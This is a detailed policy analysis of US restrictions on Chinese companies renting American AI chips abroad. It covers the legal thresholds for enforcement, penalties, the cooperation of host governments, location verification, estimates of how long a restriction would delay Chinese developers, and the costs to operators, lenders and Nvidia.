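| Criminal prosecution | A wilful violation, beyond reasonable doubt | The defendant may stay out of reach |
| Civil fine | A violation, including knowledge where the rule requires it | The company may have no American assets |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe there is a significant risk | Installed chips keep working |
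| Refusing a licence | Only that the application did not satisfy BIS | An operator may not need more chips soon |

The difference between the first and third rows explains how BIS could list Megaspeed while the Justice Department had charged only individuals. It also means a company can lose its supply of American technology without anyone proving that it broke the law. That makes the Entity List quick to use, at least in principle, but leaves innocent companies with little protection. The committee that runs the list adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, according to the Megaspeed notice in the Federal Register. A single department can therefore block a removal that the others support.

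The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil avoids most of these problems of proof. BIS would have needed evidence against Megaspeed or its suppliers to stop the company's last $787 million of chip imports. Under the November rule, it could refuse a licence without such evidence. This may be the most useful part of the rule for enforcement, although BIS will need enough staff to process the applications.

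Senators from both parties had called for tougher action in March. Their letter asked Commerce to pause or reconsider all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips going to China and to intermediaries in Southeast Asia, including Vietnam (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

### Penalties that reach a foreign operator

BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal exports of chip technology to China, as Fortune (2026) reported in May. Fines like these work well against companies with property in the United States. Cadence, a Californian maker of chip-design software that settled in July 2025, could not realistically have ignored a fine.

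The maximum civil fine is about $375,000 for each violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. If an operator signs an illegal rental contract worth $27 million and expects a 30 per cent profit margin, it stands to gain $8.1 million, but would face a maximum fine of $54 million if BIS caught it. If BIS would impose the maximum, the contract is worth the risk only if the chance of having to pay is below 15 per cent. More generally, if *m* is the profit margin, the chance of a fine has to be at least *m*/2 to deter the operator.

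That calculation is too optimistic for an operator with no American assets, because BIS may never collect. BIS also usually settles for less than the maximum fine. If the typical fine were a quarter of the maximum, the chance of paying it would have to be 60 per cent.

The threat of up to 20 years in prison is a stronger deterrent, but the Justice Department must first take the defendant into custody. That is easy when the scheme operates in the United States, as it did with a ring described by The Wire China that tried to smuggle around 7,000 chips. China has no extradition treaty with the United States. Singapore and Malaysia do, but they generally extradite people only for conduct that is also a crime under their own law. Lying to a supplier about who is buying a server would probably meet that requirement, as fraud, but openly renting chips to a Chinese company probably would not.

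The threat of cutting off future supply reaches further, because a cloud company needs newer chips to keep its customers. BIS normally refuses licences for listed companies, and Taiwanese and European server makers that supply them risk losing their own access to American technology. Unlike some Treasury sanctions, being listed does not freeze a company's money, but banks and customers may leave anyway.

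Listing a company has less effect on what it already owns. Megaspeed can keep running installed chips that it imported legally. But if the chips reached it illegally, US regulations forbid anyone who knows about the violation from using, servicing, financing or moving them. A customer or landlord in Malaysia could be breaking US law by continuing to use them, which gives outsiders a reason to stop dealing with a company once strong evidence of a violation becomes public.

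This leverage is strongest against companies such as Nscale that want to keep growing and sell shares in the United States, and weakest against an operator that plans to close after one contract. Such an operator could buy chips, rent them to a restricted company for three years and then close, and its owners could start again under another name. BIS tries to prevent this by listing related companies together, as it did with Megaspeed's affiliates, but it has to know who the owners are.

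### Whether host governments will help

American officials cannot search a building in another country, such as Malaysia, without the consent of the company and usually of the host government. Under BIS policy, if a government prevents an end-use check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a public list of buyers it cannot verify. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, even if the company was willing to let inspectors in.

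BIS also punishes companies for obstructing checks. According to a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), it listed an Indian company, AR Sales, for evasive behaviour that had prevented end-use checks or made them inaccurate, and for diverting goods to Russia or trying to.

The remote-access rule also threatens whole countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. It may also blacklist foreign companies that take part in evasion, or temporarily ban exports to them. BIS does not define tolerating evasion. A government might fail to act because it sympathises with the companies, has no law against renting out computing power or has too few investigators, and the threat would be fair only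 in the first case.

Malaysia has reason to take the threat seriously. Its data centres draw only about an eighth of the power the national utility has approved for them, so most of the planned construction still needs chips. But cutting off Malaysia would also hurt American cloud companies there, so the most severe penalties are less credible. Host governments may also resent the pressure and cooperate slowly as a result.

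Singapore has gone furthest in using its own law. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up, in a case involving about $390 million worth of servers. Police also investigated Megaspeed over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found insufficient evidence to charge Alice Huang but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

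Prime Minister Lawrence Wong described the limits of this approach in November, saying that Singapore was "focusing on whether Megaspeed might have breached any Singapore laws", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). He also said that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get round American controls. Singapore can prosecute a customer that lies about its identity, but if the operator knows who the customer is and rents to it openly, there may be no lie and so no offence.

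Malaysia's main measure has a similar gap. Since July 2025, high-performance AI chips of American origin can't be exported, transshipped or moved in transit without a permit and 30 days' notice. That could stop some of the shipments that Kondi found, but it doesn't cover rentals, because the chips stay in the country. To enforce the remote-access rule themselves, Singapore and Malaysia would need to make certain rentals illegal or require operators to report them. Otherwise, they can inspect buildings and share information, but the US would have to prosecute the rental itself.

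Secrecy laws can slow that sharing. Banks in Singapore and Malaysia generally need a basis in local law to disclose a customer's account information, so American investigators usually have to go through local authorities. European data protection law, which Norway and Iceland also apply, generally does not recognise a foreign agency's demand for personal data unless an international agreement supports it. Names and login records can be personal data, though most of a contract is not. China's Data Security Law is stricter and forbids companies from giving foreign law enforcement any data stored in China without official approval. BIS is unlikely to get proof that a Singaporean shell company belongs to a restricted company if the only proof is in Shanghai.

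Investigators can avoid some of these obstacles by going to American companies for information. Nvidia had to answer for its sales to Megaspeed whether or not Singapore approved of the request. US courts can also order American cloud companies to produce records that they control abroad, including Oracle's records from Johor. BIS could require British or Singaporean operators to provide access to their records as a condition of a licence. An operator that refused would lose its licence without BIS having to go to court. Such a condition is probably the best substitute for a host government's help, but it works only with operators that apply for a licence.

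### Checking where a chip is

Some members of Congress want chips to help prove their location. In one common design, the manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Since the signal travels both ways, a reply that takes *t* milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 100*t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres, a range that includes Johor. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Network congestion also causes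 delays, so a slow reply justifies an investigation but does not prove smuggling.

The method fails if someone extracts a chip's key and uses it to reply from another machine. Chips also can't reply when they are switched off or disconnected. This could happen to thousands of chips for innocent reasons, and the government would need to decide how to respond, as well as who runs the servers. But BIS, which has one officer covering Southeast Asia, could use even an imperfect system to choose which buyers to visit first.

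Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. The Senate bill would give Commerce 180 days to require that advanced chips have location verification before they are exported. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved to an unauthorized location or been tampered with. Congress did not pass either bill in 2025, and both lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it acts first. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed software that could show which country a chip was in, but customers could choose whether to install it, and a company planning to smuggle chips presumably would not.

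Location verification would help much more with smuggling than with renting. A chip in Johor would correctly report its location even while a company in Shanghai was renting it to train a model. If the checks made smuggling harder, some Chinese buyers would probably try to rent instead, and BIS would depend even more on operators' records to find them.

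## How much security would restricting access buy?

Cutting Chinese companies off from all the chips they rent outside China would probably set their AI development back by about five months, or by two to three months if they replaced half of the lost computing power. The November rule will achieve less as long as data centres in the United States stay open to Chinese companies. The rule will also do little to keep today's AI models from China's military, which can run them on a few chips of its own.

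### The case for restriction

A rented chip does the same calculations as a bought one. If the United States has good reason not to sell Tencent 15,000 B200s, it has the same reason to stop Tencent from renting them. Even Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who argues against tighter controls, told senators on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, according to Rogelberg.

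Mike Lawler, the Republican who introduced the House version of the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. Tan notes that the House Select Committee on China has given similar warnings. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) lists Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat, as Lawler's partner in the House.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) set out the argument for restricting access in a February letter to Senate leaders, also signed by people from three other organisations. The signatories argue that Chinese developers are short of computing power, that renting it relieves the shortage, and that the resulting models help China's armed forces and spy agencies as well as its companies.

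There is good evidence for the shortage. A Tencent cloud executive quoted in the letter called limited computing resources the company's most severe problem in developing AI. Other Chinese executives have complained that US restrictions are holding back the country's AI, according to Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026). Executives may exaggerate to excuse a weak product, but Tencent is unlikely to have agreed to pay $1.2 billion for chips in Japan if it had enough at home.

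The evidence on military use is more indirect. The signatories cite a study by CSET, a Georgetown research centre, of thousands of AI-related contracts from the Chinese military (PLA). Nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. The signatories also quote a senior US official who said that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. Both points suggest that the PLA benefits from commercial AI, but neither shows that any particular military system was developed on rented chips. The letter's best example of a customer that most Americans would not want to serve is iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions over human rights. The *Financial Times* found that it had used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

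The clearest evidence of danger concerns hacking. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese AI models. The report cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu publishes the model's weights, so anyone can download it, and the committees say that a user can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

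Zhipu was already on the Entity List, so the chip controls had not stopped it. Supporters of restriction can take this as a reason to close the remaining gaps, while opponents can take it as a sign that closing them will not help. Who is right depends on how Zhipu got its computing power and how much it learned from American models.

The last step in the argument, that a longer American lead makes the United States safer, is the hardest to test because it depends on how AI will develop. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes two camps. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, which could give whoever gets there first a decisive advantage. They also argue that American developers can slow down for safety only if Chinese developers do too. Huang's camp expects AI to keep improving gradually.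 Five months could matter enormously if the first camp is right, but if Huang is right, the benefit is closer to having each new model five months before a competitor.

### What a company could use instead

A substitute weakens a restriction only if companies can get more of it than they would have had anyway. In the short run, Chinese-made chips largely do not meet this condition. China cannot make enough advanced AI chips even for its own companies (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*), so Chinese developers will use whatever Huawei can produce whether or not they can also rent chips abroad.

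Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, or less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to a processor quickly. About half of these chips use slower memory and can do only part of the work of running a trained model well. Another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

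Another estimate is lower still. The Hudson Institute cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or 155,000 to 400,000 H100s if one B300 counts as 2.5 H100s. Huawei's chips may also perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C performed 60 per cent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, whereas ChinaTalk counts each one as 77 per cent of an H100.

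**Licensed H200s.** The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell it to China with a presumption of denial. Under the January rule, BIS reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it qualifies for case-by-case review, while the B200, at 36,000, does not.

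The seller has to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order. Total shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States, where the government charges a 25 per cent tariff on them. The easier policy applies only to buyers in China and Macau, not to Chinese companies' own data centres elsewhere.

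Washington approved H200 sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Published figures for how many chips each company may buy range from 75,000 (King) to 100,000 (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). At 100,000 each, the ten companies would have a million H200s, about as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent abroad. One company's allowance of 100,000 would be 132 times the November rule's limit on renting.

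In practice Beijing has let in very few of the licensed chips. Several large internet companies have received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more are in Hong Kong while Beijing withholds approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. That sales figure is hard to reconcile with the count in Hong Kong, because 600,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters, or the count may be too high.

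If the count is right, Beijing could replace more than half of the rented computing power by releasing chips that Nvidia has already delivered. It has held them back to push companies towards Chinese chips, and it can do so partly because those companies can rent better ones elsewhere. Ending the rentals would give Beijing a reason to release the chips. To prevent this, the United States would have to stop further H200 sales and find a way to block the chips already delivered.

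**Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 480,000 of them in 2025 alone, three times as many as the year before. To replace half of the computing power Chinese companies rent within a year, smugglers would have to bring in roughly 500,000 more than they did in 2025, about doubling their rate, while BIS is requiring licences for shipments to the countries they have used most. Malaysia appears to have been an important one of these. *Geopolitics of AI*, also from Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

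Konstantin Pilz of the Center for Technology and Statecraft expects smugglers to move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the same budget buys fewer. Smuggled chips could replace some rentals, but probably not most within a year.

**Data centres in the United States** may be the easiest replacement, since the rule does not cover them. They already provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American chips, so Chinese companies would have to move the other 87 per cent, or about 890,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a tenth of the nine million that King estimates are available to rent commercially worldwide.

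Most of those chips already have customers, but the rule does not take any chips off the market. When an operator in Malaysia loses ByteDance, it will look for another customer, perhaps a European company that would otherwise have rented in Virginia. ByteDance could then rent the capacity in Virginia. Long contracts would slow this down, and some Chinese companies may avoid American data centers because American intelligence agencies can watch them more easily there. But if Chinese companies can still rent in the United States, the rule may do little to the largest ones beyond making them spend time and money on moving.

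**Training on American models' answers.** A developer can also reduce the computing power it needs through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. The House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had distilled American models through fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation.

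Training on another model's answers takes very little computing power. Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 10,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on them would take about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations. That is 1/1,500 of what the model's original training took, and 330 B200s, just under the rule's limit, could do it in about two hours. The developer still needs a good model to start from, and copying alone is unlikely to produce a better model than the one copied. But cloud controls can hardly affect this method, which is most useful to developers trying to catch up.

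**Foreign operators.** Chinese developers can also let foreign companies serve users abroad. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, and at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer its latest model to their customers, often on American chips. The November rule does not stop these companies, because they are not supplying computing power to a restricted company. A developer that relies on them earns less from each user but can keep its own chips for training.

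### How long the delay would be

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose a developer's computing power multiplies by *g* every year and a restriction removes a share *s* of it. The developer keeps 1 − *s* of what it had, and it takes *T* years of growth to return to the old level, where (1 − *s*)*g*^*T* = 1. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(*g*)

If the developer loses 40 per cent of its computing power and normally triples it every year, *T* is 0.51/1.10, or 0.46 years (about five and a half months). If it replaces half of what it lost, *s* falls to 20 per cent and the delay to under two and a half months. The delay stays the same length as long as the developer's computing power keeps growing at the same rate as before.

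Tripling is a reasonable assumption for the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's has been growing about fourfold a year. The table sets *g* at 3 and applies the formula to published estimates of how much Chinese companies would lose.

| What China loses | Share of its compute | Delay if nothing is replaced | Delay if half is replaced |
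|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals outside the United States only | 31% | 4.1 months | 1.9 months |
| All rentals, from ChinaTalk's figures | 36% | 4.9 months | 2.2 months |
| All rentals, from King's low estimate | 38% | 5.1 months | 2.3 months |
| Rentals, smuggled chips and H200s, from Rhodium Group's figures | 50% | 7.6 months | 3.1 months |

ChinaTalk's range for rentals, 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents, implies a delay of three to seven and a half months if Chinese companies replaced none of the lost computing power. King's share comes from the estimate that renting adds over 60 per cent to the computing power that Chinese companies have at home. Rhodium Group does not give a share, but it estimates that strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise the American advantage in computing power in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. If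 the American total stayed the same, China's would have to fall by half.

These are national averages, and the effect would vary widely between developers. A company that rented 70 per cent of its computing power and replaced none of it would fall 13 months behind, while one that used only chips in China would lose nothing. ByteDance would probably lose more than most.

The formula also assumes that growth continues at the same rate after the loss. A developer that lost 40 per cent of its computing power and could then only double the rest each year, instead of tripling it, would be 14 months behind after two years, and the gap would keep growing. Growth could slow in this way if Chinese companies had to rely on Huawei. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, the effect of strict controls depends on how fast Chinese chip production grows. If it grows slowly, the United States has 17 times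 China's computing power under strict controls, compared with 5 times if Chinese companies can rent through American cloud companies. If it grows quickly, the advantage is 5 times instead of 3. Compared with allowing rental, strict controls would therefore cut China's computing power by about 70 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second.

Other omissions make the formula's estimate of the delay too high. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If better methods tripled what each chip could achieve every year, while the number of chips also tripled, *g* would in effect be 9 and every delay in the table would be half as long. Developers can also shift their remaining chips to training. A developer that had been using 40 per cent of its computing power to serve customers could lose 40 per cent and still train its next model on time, although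 it would lose revenue.

China could also concentrate its remaining chips on a few projects. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China has enough chips to match the largest American training runs despite having far fewer overall. Its example of a leading run used about 100,000 chips, less than 4 per cent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use. Matching American runs will get harder as they grow, and CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030. Competing Chinese companies would also have to pool their chips, either voluntarily or because the government made them.

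Two to five months seems a fair estimate of the delay from a restriction that also covered American data centres, at least for the first year or two. A delay that short can still have some value. According to the House committees, Zhipu matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability about five months after the model's American developer judged it too dangerous to release. If losing rented chips had delayed Zhipu by another five months, banks and software companies would have had twice as long to find and fix the weaknesses such a model can exploit.

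### Slowing companies and denying the military

Keeping AI from the PLA is a different task from slowing ByteDance or Alibaba, because the PLA can use a model that someone else has trained. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. One server with eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the whole model. The server's TPP is about 126,000, or 1 per cent of the November rule's threshold.

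The PLA also has other ways to get a few servers. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that universities with close ties to the Chinese defence industry, such as Tsinghua, have obtained restricted Nvidia chips. The 56 chips that Kondi traced to Chinese universities and research institutes would fill seven such servers. A military would also be reckless to put its secrets in a foreign company's data centre, where the operator or an intelligence agency might read them. Autonomous weapons need a chip on board anyway.

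Restricting rentals can therefore affect the PLA mainly through the commercial models it will use in future. If Alibaba's next model arrives four months late, any military system that depends on it could be late too. CSET's finding about civilian suppliers makes this route plausible, but CSET counted suppliers and did not measure how much the PLA depends on them or how much computing power they rent. The effect on weapons is likely to be small, since armed forces usually take years to put new technology into service, and a few months' delay in one component may not change the date.

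Such a delay would affect hacking and intelligence work more, because an agency can start using a better model on the day it comes out. But the PLA does not need a Chinese model for this work. It could use any good open model, or get access to a closed American one through an intermediary, as the House committees say Chinese developers have already done.

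## What would restriction cost, and who would pay?

Foreign data centre operators, many of them in Southeast Asia, and the banks that lend to them will probably bear most of the cost of the November rule. Nvidia should lose little as long as it can sell the same chips to other buyers, and American cloud companies may even gain customers. The biggest risk is that China retaliates by restricting rare earth exports, which seems unlikely for now but could cost American manufacturers more than the rentals are worth.

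### Lost sales for American companies

Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100-equivalents abroad, the same computing power as 400,000 B200s. At the $80,000 a chip that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, that comes to $32 billion. If the contracts last five to seven years, as Tan says many in Southeast Asia do, cloud companies earn $4.6 billion to $6.4 billion a year from them. This estimate is rough because older chips rent for less and Tencent's contract may be shorter.

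American companies stand to lose much less than that, because about 13 per cent of the computing power is in the United States, where the rule does not apply, and foreign companies such as Nscale run many of the data centres elsewhere. If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act and BIS used it to stop rentals in the United States, American cloud companies could lose about another $4 billion over the life of the contracts.

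Nvidia's loss would come mainly from future sales. If the number of rented chips doubled between 2026 and 2029, in line with SemiAnalysis's forecast for leasing, operators would need to buy about 330,000 H100-equivalents a year to serve Chinese customers. That is about 1.5 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, based on Epoch AI's figures. At $30,000 to $40,000 per Blackwell chip, those purchases would bring Nvidia $4 billion to $5.3 billion a year.

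A single customer can still matter to Nvidia's sales. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. That figure may include later orders, since it is well above the $4.6 billion of hardware that Megaspeed reportedly imported by the end of 2025. It is also a poor measure of what the rule costs Nvidia, because some of those chips may have been bound for China illegally.

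Supporters of restriction reply that Nvidia can sell the chips to other customers. This is convincing while AI companies are competing for chips, but would be less so if demand fell. Supporters also argue that renting chips helps Chinese developers catch up with American ones and take their customers. Nvidia counters that access to its chips keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Both arguments could be true, in which case a restriction would move some income from Nvidia to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

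American cloud companies have a further advantage in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because they are exempt from the new destination licence and their local competitors are not. American companies are already investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to Tan. Some of the business that local operators lose will therefore go to American companies.

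### The cost of checking customers

For large contracts, the checks themselves should be cheap. The smallest rental above BIS's limit would cost about $27 million. If a provider spent $50,000 investigating the customer's owners, that would add 0.2 per cent to the cost.

Reorganising a data centre could cost more. An operator that followed Morrison Foerster's suggestion to set aside 1,000 chips for restricted companies could not rent them to other customers when they were idle. If 10 per cent of them went unused as a result, the operator would forgo about $8 million over a contract at Tencent's price.

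Restrictions may burden lawful customers in other ways. A European company with a few Chinese shareholders could have to disclose details of its ownership, or a provider could turn it away because refusing is cheaper than investigating. These burdens are hard to measure because providers do not have to tell anyone whom they have refused.

American universities already need licences to share some controlled technology with foreign students and researchers. *AI Export Controls*, a paper from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, argues that broad new laws could also require universities to get licences before those students use chips and cloud services.

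The November rule does not do this, because it does not cover data centres in the United States. The concern applies more to the House version of the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate access by any foreign person. BIS could still exempt small users. A student who rents eight B200s for a research project uses about 2 per cent of the computing power the November rule allows.

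BIS also issued the rule without first asking for comments, so companies could not point out unclear or expensive provisions before it took effect. Supporters can reply that advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to secure more chips, which they were already trying to do. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) cites a Reuters report from 12 November, four days before BIS filed the rule, that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing capacity abroad.

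### Data centres built for Chinese customers

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Much less than that is at risk, because the total includes data centres for American companies and other customers. Loans are a better guide to who is in difficulty. 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts data centre lending in Southeast Asia at $49 billion, up from almost nothing two years earlier, and lists four loans in trouble.

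| Borrower | Loan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, owned by Bain Capital | $6.6 billion | Lenders postponed their checks on the loan |
| Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company | $480 million | Banks asked further questions |
| Digital Halo, backed by Partners Group | $372 million | One bank withdrew |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | A private credit fund withdrew |

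The four loans total about $7.8 billion, or 16 per cent of the region's data centre lending, and Bridge accounts for 85 per cent of that $7.8 billion. The total measures delayed borrowing rather than lost money. Faisal reports in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026) that nobody had reported a cancelled deal by late November. Dina reports in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (2026) that Citi and JPMorgan added terms on US export controls to the Bridge loan.

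Banks may also require borrowers to show a US licence before drawing money to buy chips. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, describes this change in The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). This condition would protect the bank, but the whole project would then depend on how quickly BIS handles applications.

Investors are hesitating too. DayOne, ByteDance's largest data centre supplier, has paused its plan to list shares in the United States. Some of this caution might have come anyway, because people in the industry already thought parts of the market were overheated.

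An operator's loss depends on how quickly it can replace its customer. Suppose it has rented 2,304 B200s to a Chinese company for five years at $80,000 a chip, or $184 million in all. After one year it has to end the contract, with $147 million still due. If it takes six months to find another customer, who pays 20 per cent less, the operator loses about $44 million, or 30 per cent of that $147 million. An operator with large debts might not survive that, but the chips and the building would keep most of their value.

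Data centre operators in Johor should be able to replace customers fairly easily, because data centres there have almost no vacant capacity. It would be harder if many operators lost their Chinese customers at once, because rents would probably fall. Rents would probably fall less if those customers moved to data centres in the United States.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) cites a CNBC report that resale listings of Nvidia chips have risen since BIS announced the rule. Some owners may therefore already be selling.

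Supporters argue that investors should have known the law might change if they signed seven-year contracts after the House passed its first bill on remote access in 2024 and another in January 2026. The argument is weaker for operators that signed earlier, when BIS's published opinions treated renting as a service outside its rules. BIS could spare some of them by licensing existing contracts, though each licence would reduce the security benefit.

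### Delays for buyers with no Chinese customers

The five-country licence requirement affects companies that have nothing to do with China. Suppose a Malaysian bank wants 64 B200s to detect fraud. The chips' total processing performance is about 2.3 million, less than a fifth of the limit on renting, and no Chinese company will use them. The supplier still needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia.

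The delays began within a week of the rule taking effect. Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to stop sending servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026). The companies were still working out how to comply, and it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. One cloud executive told the newspaper there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence.

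Licensing could be slow even after companies know what to do. According to American Action Forum, the process often involves the State, Defense and Energy departments as well as BIS, with several rounds of questions. BIS's small staff must also answer all applications from data centres that already serve Chinese customers by 17 February.

Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, who chairs the Malaysian Investment Development Authority, expects no short-term effect on existing businesses, according to Malaysiakini's *US licensing rules for Nvidia chips unlikely to affect Malaysia* (2026). The government is still studying the longer-term effects and has given companies a week to comment. Zafrul's view is plausible for operators whose chips are already running, but a company with a finished building and no chips will feel the effect immediately.

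The bank in the example can easily rent from an American cloud company in Malaysia instead, or from any provider in Japan or Australia. Users therefore lose fairly little, unless they need to keep their data in the country or on their own machines. The Malaysian cloud company that would otherwise have served the bank still loses its business.

Supporters would say a general requirement is necessary because smugglers pose as ordinary buyers. That justifies checking buyers in Malaysia, but not taking a long time to do it. BIS could reduce this cost faster than any of the others by publishing guidance and deciding simple applications within a few weeks.

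### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

Some analysts fear that strict American rules will push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips and cloud services. Tan explains that operators may prefer a supplier that does not make them investigate their customers. A lot of business is at stake. Tan cites a forecast that Southeast Asia's market for data centre space will grow 42 per cent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years.

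But China has very few advanced chips to sell. Tan describes a severe shortage of Chinese AI chips for export, and Chinese companies already want more chips than Huawei can make.

Production forecasts give an upper limit on what China could export. If Huawei exported a tenth of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, foreign buyers would get 88,000, which is less computing power than Megaspeed alone reportedly bought. Under the Institute for Progress's lower forecast, a tenth of Huawei's output would be 15,500 to 40,000 H100-equivalents.

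Huawei's exports may not grow much in the next two years either, because it is short of memory. If its output were about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028, as Epoch AI thinks possible, and Nvidia had doubled its output by then, Huawei would make about 440,000 H100-equivalents, half of what it makes now. If it exported a tenth of those, that would be 44,000.

The rule could reduce Chinese chip exports further in the short run. A Chinese company that loses access to rented chips in Malaysia will want more Huawei chips at home, which leaves fewer for foreign customers. Beijing could still send some abroad to win influence, and a few thousand chips would be enough for a government project in Indonesia or Brazil. That would be a diplomatic success for China, but it would hardly affect Nvidia's sales.

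Chinese cloud services have the same problem. Alibaba can offer computing power in Southeast Asia only if it has chips there, and US rules restrict its access to Nvidia chips. It can more easily offer finished AI models, which use fewer chips.

The argument will be stronger in the 2030s if Chinese factories solve their memory problem. A customer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips may not switch back when American licences become easier to get. For now, the bigger danger to American suppliers is that customers postpone projects, or are less willing to choose them later, because they no longer trust the supply. When BIS announced the rule, it said it wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes, and long delays for Malaysian banks would work against that goal.

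### What US intelligence agencies could lose

When a Chinese developer rents chips from an American cloud company, US agencies might learn about its new model through that company before the model is released. Tan notes that providers generally say they do not monitor customers' work but are technically able to. The agencies would lose that opportunity if restrictions forced the developer to leave.

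The main legal power is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets the government order an American provider to help collect foreign intelligence about a foreigner outside the United States. The government does not need a warrant for each target, but a special court reviews the general procedures for choosing targets and handling their data.

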